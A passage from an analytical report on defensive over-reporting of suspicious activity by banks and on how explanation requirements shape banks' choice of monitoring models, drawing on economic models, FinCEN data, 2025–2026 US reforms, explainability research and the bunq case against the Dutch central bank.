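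A more accurate monitoring model could reduce defensive reporting with no change in the law. If the review in the example were right only 90 per cent of the time, an innocent-looking customer would have a 0.11 per cent chance of being a launderer, and the bank would file on everyone even at the original penalty.

The most questionable assumption is that the government learns only whether a report exists. A suspicious activity report (SAR) includes a narrative, which can convey how strong the suspicion is, and investigators can search millions of reports by name without reading them all. Takáts anticipates this objection and argues that a short report cannot contain everything a bank knows about its customer. That is true, but it better supports the claim that excessive reporting gradually dilutes information than the claim that it destroys all of it.

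### Tests of the model

Takáts compares the model with American figures. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions were filing to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

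These figures fit the model, but they are only a handful of yearly national totals. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases after September 2001. The comparison is also valid only if the amount of laundering stayed about constant, and estimates of that amount are very rough.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses Italian data to provide a better test of defensive reporting. The data cover inspections at banks and the number and quality of the reports each bank filed before and after. The study uses a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change at inspected banks with the change at others over the same period. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and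 the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

So pressure from a supervisor does not always produce useless reports. This does not necessarily contradict Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. An inspector can also criticise poor reports, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the failure to report.

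### When only silence needs an explanation

Suppose the bank in the example must now write an explanation whenever it closes an alert. Filing is cheaper than closing when

chance of laundering > (cost of filing − cost of explaining a closure) / expected penalty

If filing a report costs $1,000 and the penalty is $1,000,000, an explanation that costs $900 lowers the threshold for filing from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

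| Cost of explaining a closed alert | Filing threshold | Reports filed | Reports that name a launderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1% | 590 | 16% |
| $400 | 0.06% | 590 | 16% |
| $900 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 10,000 | 1% |

The change comes at about $469, where the threshold drops below the 0.053 per cent chance that an innocent-looking customer is laundering money. A bank that graded alerts more finely than "suspicious" or "innocent" could still close the safest ones at $900. At $1,000, closing an alert saves nothing, so the bank files on any customer it cannot completely rule out. An explanation duty that applies only to decisions not to report therefore encourages over-reporting, even if every explanation is accurate.

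The EU's coming duty to record every assessment applies whether an alert is reported or closed, but the extra writing will probably fall mainly on closed alerts, because a report already contains most of the reasons for filing it. A duty that added the same work to both choices would leave the threshold for reporting unchanged, whereas this one may lower it.

Software that explains alerts can also encourage analysts to file reports. A feature attribution always lists some features, however weak the alert. Analysts can repeat the list in a report, but if they close the alert, they have to explain why those features don't justify filing. The list may also raise the expected penalty for closing an alert, because it can later be used against the bank.

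The $1,000 figure has some basis, though it may be too high. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed its members and found that a SAR takes 21.41 hours on average, as reported in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, a SAR costs about $1,070 by the survey's figure and $99 by FinCEN's.

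Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* attributes the gap partly to steps that FinCEN leaves out, such as reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. These steps do add to banks' workload, but a bank does most of this work before it knows whether it will file, so closing the case does not save the money. The extra cost of filing is probably nearer to FinCEN's figure. At $99, the threshold would be about 0.01 per cent with no explanation duty, and a closure note that took two hours would remove any reason to close an alert.

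### How many reports there are, and who uses them

American institutions filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 million in the next three years, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These totals include filings by casinos, money transmitters and other businesses as well as banks. In 2004 the total was below 700,000.

Growth alone does not show that reports are defensive, so the argument has centred on how many of them are used. The best-known figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 study of what its members spend on compliance. According to American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering*, 19 large banks reviewed 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 SARs in 2017, and law enforcement followed up on 4 per cent of those reports. That is about 26,000 reports, or one for every 600 alerts.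 Europol, the EU's police agency, gave a similarly low figure for Europe in 2017, when it said about 10 per cent of reports led to further investigation.

Both figures are old, and the American one comes from the industry that wants to file less. The 4 per cent also excludes follow-up that the bank doesn't know about, such as when an agent reads a SAR but never calls the bank. Dennis Lormel, a former FBI official, responded to doubts about both SARs and cash reports in testimony to the Senate by calling the reports "essential" to law enforcement (Lormel, 2018).

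FinCEN's newer data start from investigations instead of reports:

- Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases in fiscal year 2025. Some 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with a filing, nearly always a SAR.
- The FBI linked 38.8 per cent of its active investigations of complex financial crime, and 47.6 per cent of those in its organised drug crime programme, to a SAR or a cash report.
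- Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches. All but about 2.5 million of these came from federal partners with the data built into their own systems, so a search need not mean that a person read a report.

These figures are compatible with the banks' complaint. In the five programmes for which FinCEN gives FBI figures, the subjects of investigations appeared in about 20,000 of the year's 4.8 million SARs, or 0.4 per cent. The share that anyone uses must be higher, because the FBI is one of 464 agencies with access to the database and a report can become useful later. Even so, many investigations could benefit from the database even if most reports in it contribute to none.

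FinCEN also surveyed people who search the database. About 1,400 responded, and 91 per cent found the information valuable. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80 per cent and that it did not check whether respondents differed from non-respondents. Their answers also provide little evidence about the reports they never opened.

Better data may not be available soon. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for banks to get more feedback on their reports. FinCEN replied that it could not provide comprehensive data because it was unsure how other agencies used the reports (Baumann, 2022, in *GAO*). A later GAO survey on cash reports went to all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 60 per cent responded.

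Even a perfect count of the reports that agencies use would not measure defensive reporting, because agencies may ignore a sound report when they lack the staff to pursue it. A bank could measure it better by asking its analysts to record privately, before they file each report, how likely they think laundering is. A large group of reports rated below 1 per cent would suggest defensive reporting.

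### Whether machine learning changes the volume

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of SAR counts before and after a bank adopted machine learning or machine-drafted reports. The evidence from single systems is indirect. OCBC's model roughly doubled the number of confirmed mules. If the bank reported all of them, it filed more reports, but better ones. In contrast, the Rwandan mobile money study suggests far fewer alerts.

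Takáts predicted that technology would make filing cheaper and so encourage banks to file too many reports. If a language model cut the cost of a report in the example from $1,000 to $100, the threshold would fall to 0.01 per cent and the bank would file on everyone. Using the model to write the closure notes as well would not reverse this, because the saving on filing would remain. More accurate monitoring has the opposite effect, so technology could increase or reduce filing overall.

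National totals show no sudden jump so far. The number of SARs grew by 7 per cent in fiscal year 2023 and by about 2 per cent in each of the next two years. But those figures end in September 2025 and combine banks that use these tools with banks that don't.

### The American response

The US government has tried to reduce the work of closing an alert. Under FAQs that FinCEN and the banking regulators issued jointly on 9 October 2025, banks do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. A bank that still wants a record can usually keep it to a short statement. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* recounts that John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for the area, had acknowledged banks' complaint that examiners expected an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for such decisions.

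In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Banks and examiners came to treat this as a requirement to review every reported customer again. FinCEN has now made clear, in the same answers, that there is no such requirement.

In the example, this should bring the cost of closing an alert back towards zero, though in practice it may not fall that far. FinCEN had only ever encouraged banks to document these decisions, but documentation became an expectation anyway. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* still describes documentation as prudent. A bank that expects an examiner to ask about a closed alert will keep writing explanations whether or not the law requires them.

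A second reform concerns the penalty. On 7 April 2026 FinCEN proposed to judge anti-money-laundering programmes by their effectiveness instead of what it calls in its summary "mere technical compliance". According to the law firm Paul Weiss, if a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take enforcement or significant supervisory action over how the bank maintains it only for a "significant or systemic" failure. Federal banking regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before such action and consider its views.

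If banks believed this, the expected penalty for one missed launderer would drop sharply. In the example, a fall from $1,000,000 to $100,000 would raise the filing threshold from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

FinCEN would also have to consider whether a bank uses AI or other advanced tools effectively, with "demonstrable outputs". Paul Weiss reads this as a mitigating factor in enforcement. Deciding what counts as an output is difficult. The proposal rewards information that is highly useful to law enforcement, but a bank seldom learns which of its reports were useful. It can much more easily show how many reports it filed, and if it used that number as evidence of effectiveness, it would have a new reason to file more.

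The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that all of these were still proposals in late October, and no final rule appears to have come out by early December. The FinCEN version would take effect 12 months after it becomes final. In November FinCEN proposed further changes, this time to customer-checking rules, and the FDIC (2026) welcomed them.

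Congress or the Treasury could also raise the dollar threshold at which banks must report. According to GAO, FinCEN calculated that doubling it would have cut banks' SARs by 21 per cent in 2018. This would be a crude remedy, because well-founded reports about small sums would be lost along with the defensive ones.

Regulators still fine banks that report too little. In October 2026 the Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.2 billion against Bank of America, days after regulators fined American Express $350 million, according to *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations* (Brown, 2026). Bank of America had failed to report, or reported late, more than $5 billion in suspicious activity. Regulators described years of failures and trillions of dollars in poorly monitored transactions, which would presumably also count as systemic under the proposal.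 A compliance officer who reads about the case may still conclude that it is safer to file.

### The risk of weaker supervision

Opponents of looser rules worry that a high bar for action could stop examiners from correcting a weakness while it is small, and that a notice period gives a bank time to lobby. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described FinCEN's new role as a "gatekeeper" for enforcement. In that role, FinCEN leaders who disliked enforcement could discourage other regulators from acting, although those regulators would only have to consider FinCEN's views.

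The wider record gives the critics some support. The FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters* accuses the government of "backsliding", mainly because it has gutted the rules on disclosing who owns companies. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force and two other international bodies concluded that the United States was falling short in combating money laundering. However, the evaluation describes the country as it was during a visit in March (FATF, 2026), before FinCEN published its proposal, so supporters of the reform can cite it as evidence that the old approach was failing.

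Takáts's model lends some support to both sides, because a bank that faces too small a penalty stops monitoring. Suppose each review in the example costs $200. Reviewing 10,000 alerts and filing 590 reports then costs $2.59 million and catches 95 launderers, so the bank will do it only if the penalty for each missed launderer is at least about $27,000. If the penalty is above about $1.9 million, the bank reports everyone. Regulators could cut the penalty substantially within that range without harm, but they would need to know where real banks fall relative to the two figures, and they have no good measure of either the penalty that banks expect or the suspicion behind each report.

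## Whether explanation requirements change the choice of model

The penalty for a missed launderer affects how many reports a bank files. A requirement to explain the monitoring system could also affect which system the bank uses in the first place. A bank under such a requirement has four main options:

- It can move to an interpretable model, such as an additive score, and show the supervisor the model itself.
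- It can keep its complex model and attach an explainer such as SHAP, which leaves every alert as it was.
- It can stay with rules, which need little explaining but often miss telling combinations of features.
- It can buy a model from a vendor and refer the supervisor's questions to a company that may refuse to answer them.

People who write explanation requirements presumably hope banks will use an interpretable model, or at least a faithful explainer. But explainers are free software, so attaching one costs little, and a bank that already uses rules can comply without changing anything. The supervisor could end up with charts that may not show how the model reached its decisions, or with worse monitoring from banks that keep their rules.

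### Restricting the model or inspecting it

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should limit firms to models it can fully understand, or allow complex models and inspect a simple summary of them. In their theory, a lender builds a scoring function, and the regulator sees only the coefficients of a linear regression of the scores on a few inputs. The regulator decides what those coefficients must be, and the lender picks the function it likes best among those that comply.

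The main results rest on five assumptions:

- The lender wants to minimise its squared prediction error.
- The summary is a linear regression on a small set of inputs.
- The lender can choose from a range of functions that includes at least the linear ones.
- The regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does, and lacks only a full view of the function.
- The regulator wants scores as close as possible, in squared distance, to a target of its own.

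The regulator then controls whatever the summary captures, and the lender does as it likes with the rest. Let f be the lender's preferred function and g the regulator's. If they disagree about the right scores, a complex model with a summary serves the regulator better than a simple model exactly when

smallest error in summarising (f − g) < smallest error in summarising g

The regulator should allow complex models if the disagreement is easier to describe than everything it wants from the model. A second theorem shows that the best summary is "targeted", meaning it covers the inputs behind the disagreement, even if other inputs account for more of the scores.

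The phone-code case fits this well. Suppose the bank adds a fourth input to the three-input formula, P, which is 1 for a foreign phone code and raises the score by 0.30. The supervisor wants the same scores without P. If all sixteen patterns are equally common, and a summary consists of the average score and the effect of one input, the results are:

| What the supervisor requires | Typical distance from the scores it wants |
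|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 |
| A model that uses only the cash deposits | 0.19 |
| Any model, with a summary covering the cash deposits | 0.15 |
| Any model, with a summary covering the phone code | 0 |

Cash deposits account for more of the variation in scores than any other input, so a general-purpose summary would cover them and omit the phone code. That summary helps only because the supervisor can correct the average score. The targeted summary removes the whole problem, but the supervisor has to suspect the phone code before asking for it.

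Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. The complex model was a boosted tree ensemble, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. The regulator in this test wanted a smaller gap between minority applicants and others. The lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 per cent.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
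|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

With either summary, the complex model was fairer and more accurate than the simple one. In a second test, the regulator cared about how well the scores would hold up in a recession, and again did best with the targeted summary. Weighting Blattner and colleagues' figures by the lender's own priorities gives an error of 0.131 for the complex model with the targeted summary, 0.142 for the simple model the regulator would choose, and 0.123 for the simple model the lender would choose. Blattner and colleagues describe the complex model as better for both sides, but on these figures the lender gains only if the regulator would otherwise have dictated the simple model.

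The tests also use a very weak simple model, a regression on five of 518 variables, so they provide little evidence of what a bank would lose by using a carefully built additive score with fifty. The regulator in the theory sets coefficients for the model, which no anti-money-laundering supervisor currently does for a bank.

Blattner and colleagues note that, besides inspecting models, a regulator could wait for outcomes and fine lenders with too many defaults, which might reduce the need to restrict model complexity. A supervisor of anti-money-laundering controls seldom learns the outcomes, so it depends more on inspecting the model beforehand.

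### Explanations as part of a product

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, reach a more surprising conclusion by treating explanations as something customers shop for. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. A customer's benefit from buying, apart from a constant, is

u = θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

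Here q is the product's quality, θ is how much this customer values quality, and p is the price. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The distance |x − e| measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, and t is how much customers mind a bad fit. A firm's profit is its price times its market share, minus the cost of quality, βq². The firms choose quality first and then price, and a policymaker sets ξ to maximise the sum of profits and customer benefits.

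Making explanations mandatory usually raises this total and never lowers it, provided the policymaker picks the right level, which may be less than a full explanation. When the firms explain in different styles, each has some customers who prefer its style. Fuller explanations make the styles matter less, so the firms compete harder on price. Profits can turn negative, and if both firms leave the market, customers get no product.

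When the firms use the same style, the best level to require is the smaller of 4/(9βt) and 1. If βt = 1, the policymaker should require only 44 per cent of a full explanation. Above that level the theory has no equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that both firms would stick to. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a harm, but without an equilibrium the theory makes no prediction about what customers would get.

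The theory applies poorly to laundering alerts. Hardly anyone chooses a bank for how well it explains its alerts, and secrecy rules often prevent banks from explaining them at all. Mohammadi and colleagues also leave out customers who use explanations to manipulate the system, which is the main worry about disclosing anything to a launderer.

Their theory suits the market for monitoring software somewhat better, because the bank is the customer there and may well compare vendors' explanations. They find that a mandate adds nothing when βt is small, for example because buyers care mostly about quality. If that describes banks, a supervisor would gain little by forcing vendors to explain their models. But a bad explanation also harms the bank's own customers and the supervisor, and the theory omits both.

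The theory also cannot show whether a mandate changes the choice of model, because it assumes that quality and explanation are independent, so that a firm can explain more without making its model less accurate.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

That assumption comes from Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 urged developers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. The argument has two main premises:

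1. A post-hoc explanation must sometimes misdescribe the model. If it never did, it would be equivalent to the model, and the developer could use it instead.
2. An interpretable model can usually be about as accurate. As Mohammadi and colleagues summarise it, Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". On structured data with meaningful features, logistic regression and short decision lists often do about as well as neural networks and boosted trees once someone has prepared the data properly.

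If both premises hold, a bank that uses a black box gives up a reliable account of its decisions and gets almost nothing in return.

The first premise is true of surrogate models but not of every explanation. "Without the wire you would have scored 0.30" is a partial explanation that is entirely true of the bank's model, even though nobody could use it to score customers. Rudin's conclusion still applies when a supervisor or a customer needs to know more than one such fact.

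Payment data seem to contradict the second premise. Shahbazi and colleagues found that a graph network reached an average precision of 64.9 per cent on IBM's synthetic transactions, against 38.5 per cent for a tree ensemble. Average precision is the share of illicit transactions above a given point in a list ranked by score, averaged over successive points down the list. Only about one transaction in a thousand was illicit, so both models did far better than chance.

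However, a tree ensemble is not interpretable either, so the comparison cannot show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a model that people can read. The gap may also come from the information available to each model rather than from its complexity. A graph network learns about an account's neighbours automatically, while a tree ensemble uses only the inputs it is given. OCBC gives its trees summaries of each customer's connections, and a short additive score could use the same summaries. Rudin's premise is about data with meaningful features, and for laundering those would have to include features that describe connections between accounts.

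Synthetic data probably favour graph networks, because the schemes in the IBM data have definite shapes. In an early comparison on real bitcoin transactions, a graph network did worse than a random forest. OCBC's large improvement doesn't show whether trees outperform graph networks, because the bank compared its trees with rules.

Research elsewhere in finance gives Rudin some support. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which some interpretable models performed excellently at a fairly low "cost of explainability". But investment returns and loan defaults are easier to observe than laundering, so a result from those fields may not apply to laundering detection.

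A fair test would give an additive score, a tree ensemble and a graph network the same network features and compare how many launderers each finds among the few hundred customers the bank can investigate. It should let the additive score include some interactions. In the three-input example, the best purely additive score misses one of the two patterns that should raise an alert. Adding one term for cash and a wire together makes the score match the bank's model exactly, and the score remains easy to read.

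When a model has hundreds of inputs, it is hard to know which term to add. A complex model could help identify it without being used to score customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests a similar arrangement, in which insurers use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. A bank could train a tree ensemble, find its strongest interactions, add them to the readable score and measure the remaining performance gap. If the gap was small, Rudin's argument would hold for that bank.

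### What banks say they do

Surveys suggest that many firms attach explainers to complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which the most widely used explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, a ranking of the inputs a model relies on most. They also cite a 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, and the accounting firm EY, in which explainability was the issue firms raised most often when discussing AI with supervisors. Firms therefore take explainability seriously, but neither finding shows that any of them chose a different model because of it.

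For *Legal implications of automated suspicious transaction monitoring* (2024), Turksen, Benson and Adamyk interviewed twelve people in autumn 2022: managers at seven Ukrainian banks, two managers at the country's central bank and three managers of software companies. The banks mostly monitored transactions with rules and simple algorithms such as logistic regression. Some also used graph databases to show staff how customers were connected.

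The central bank neither required nor banned particular technologies, but it had clear requirements for interpreting models used in risk and financial monitoring. It had none for uses such as recognising customers' faces. In line with this, the banks were cautious about using complex models in monitoring but readily adopted them in marketing and customer service.

The bankers' main reason for that pattern was that the law kept changing. During the war the list of sanctioned people changed every week, and one large bank released new monitoring rules at least every two weeks. Its own staff can change a rule quickly, whereas a complex model may need retraining and testing. Banks also face much higher fines for missing a laundering payment than for badly aiming an advertisement. Explanation requirements would produce the same pattern if they discourage complex models, and twelve interviews are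 not enough to separate these effects.

The bankers also disliked buying monitoring models. They regarded a bought model as a black box, worried that criminals might find its weaknesses, and wanted their own staff to be able to correct it. The bank that used machine learning most widely, including for monitoring, had 1,200 IT employees. Small banks often cannot build such models and find vendors expensive, so a strict explanation requirement might lead them to use rules while large banks develop complex models in-house.

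How supervisors treat vendors will affect whether explanation requirements change a bank's choice of model. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Japan's guidance accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model on the best information available. This lets the bank leave part of the explanation to the vendor, which the stricter rule in the United Arab Emirates does not allow.

Evite and colleagues interviewed twenty finance professionals in 2025, including executives, developers and regulators in several regions. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as non-negotiable, and considered a system without them a liability however transparent it was. Ease of understanding mattered later, when it affected whether people trusted and used the system. If this is typical, a bank will reject a model that can't provide a legally required explanation, but may weigh an explanation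 that is only good practice against cost and speed.

None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring explanations. Researchers would need to compare similar banks with and without a requirement, or the same banks before and after one takes effect. The EU's new rules could make this comparison possible in July 2027, when bank customers gain a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Researchers would need to record which models banks use before that date, and a bank with branches inside and outside the EU would be especially informative.

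### bunq and the Dutch central bank

The online bank bunq went to court over its choice of technology after De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and supervisor, formally instructed it in 2019 to change how it checked customers. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer what the account was for. bunq argued that it could get this information in other ways, such as by analysing data. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed* adds that DNB thought bunq's use of AI and similar technologies did not lead to adequate checks or monitoring.

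On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that DNB had not proved bunq's screening method unlawful. DNB's complaint about bunq's monitoring of existing business customers also failed because, as Silicon Canals reports, DNB had not made clear why bunq should ask them further questions. But the tribunal found that bunq had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists two more breaches that the tribunal upheld, concerning the owners behind corporate customers and the extra checks on politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions).

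bunq (2022) called the case a landmark and described DNB's approach as antiquated. The ruling is narrower than that suggests. It left bunq free to choose its method because the supervisor had to prove a breach and could not, but it did not establish that a bank may use a model it cannot explain. Silicon Canals reports that bunq had explained how its method worked and why it reduced the risk of laundering. The case therefore shows that a bank can defend machine learning against a supervisor that prefers a questionnaire, at least if it is willing to describe what the system does.

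The conflict between DNB and bunq continued. A Rotterdam court reduced some of bunq's earlier fines in August 2023, as DNB recounts, and both sides said they would rather look ahead than appeal. In May 2025 DNB fined bunq again under the anti-money-laundering act. bunq objected, and DNB answered in October with a 93-page decision, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025). Other banks may conclude that an unusual method is lawful but expensive to defend.

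### An incentive in the American guidance

The current US guidance on model risk could also affect what banks choose, because it covers complex statistical models but neither fixed rules nor generative AI. Its boundary has little to do with whether anyone can understand the system:

| System | Can a person follow it? | Does the guidance cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules set by experts | Yes | No |
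| Additive score estimated from past cases | Yes | Probably |
| Tree ensemble | No | Yes |
| Language model that triages alerts | No | No |

A bank that wants to avoid the guidance could have experts write rules to raise alerts and use a language model to triage those alerts. Nothing in that process would fall under the guidance, and the language model, its least readable part, would decide which customers an investigator looks at. The bank would not choose the additive score, although it is the statistical model a supervisor could most easily check.

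The incentive is probably weak. The agencies have said they will not criticise banks for departing from the guidance, and examiners can still ask how a system works. FinCEN's proposal to give banks credit for effective use of AI would encourage them to use statistical models as well as language models. British principles are harder to avoid because they also cover complex rules. If American banks move towards rules combined with language models, the guidance would be one possible cause, along with the falling cost of language models.

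### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry instead that supervisors will keep out good models because nobody can explain them. Existing guidance usually demands more scrutiny for riskier models and counts complexity as a risk, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss commentary on their paper, goes further and states that the current rules, strictly applied, in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

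They propose that banks set standards of explainability for each kind of use, with higher standards where a decision affects customers or a mistake would be costly. A bank that wants a complex model should justify it by comparing its performance with simpler models in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model falls short of the standard, the supervisor could still allow it on three conditions:

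- It performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models.
- The shortfall in explainability is limited, given how risky the use is.
- The bank adds safeguards, such as repeated stability tests, closer monitoring of outputs, better data controls, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that halt the model automatically in extreme situations.

They suggest tighter limits on models that calculate a bank's required capital. A supervisor could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum for the result.

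This would at least force banks to make the comparison missing from the debate over Rudin's premise. It also treats the trade-off as something to demonstrate in each case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the view, held by Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones.

The first condition is very hard to apply to money laundering. If a bank measures accuracy against its past reports, a complex model that has learned the analysts' bias from phone codes will look more accurate than a simple model that has not. The bank would then earn an exemption from explaining its model partly because the model had copied the bias that an explanation might reveal. To avoid this, the bank would need cases from outside its own reporting, such as police seizure orders, and thorough reviews of a random sample of customers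 with no alerts.

CDBF raises a practical objection to the second condition, because it is unclear when the gap between expected and possible explainability is too large. Tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency could provide numbers, but no supervisor has set a passing score, and banks would have an incentive to choose the test on which their explainer did best.

The safeguards vary in how much they would help. The phone-code model would pass any stability test, since it adds 0.30 every time. Human oversight would do little if analysts saw only the customers the model had flagged. Automatic shutdown is a particular problem in monitoring because the bank would still have a legal duty to look for suspicious payments, so it would need another system ready to take over, most likely its old rules.

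A bank could keep those rules running all the time, similar to the capital floor that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest. The complex model could then add alerts but never suppress one that a basic rule had raised. A supervisor could require less explanation of such a model, since its mistakes could not cause the bank to miss anything the rules would catch. But the bank would still have to investigate the rules' false positives, so it would lose much of the saving it hoped for. The arrangement would also not help a customer flagged only by the complex model. If the bank closed her account through a fully automated decision, she would still be entitled to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and no banking supervisor can waive that right.
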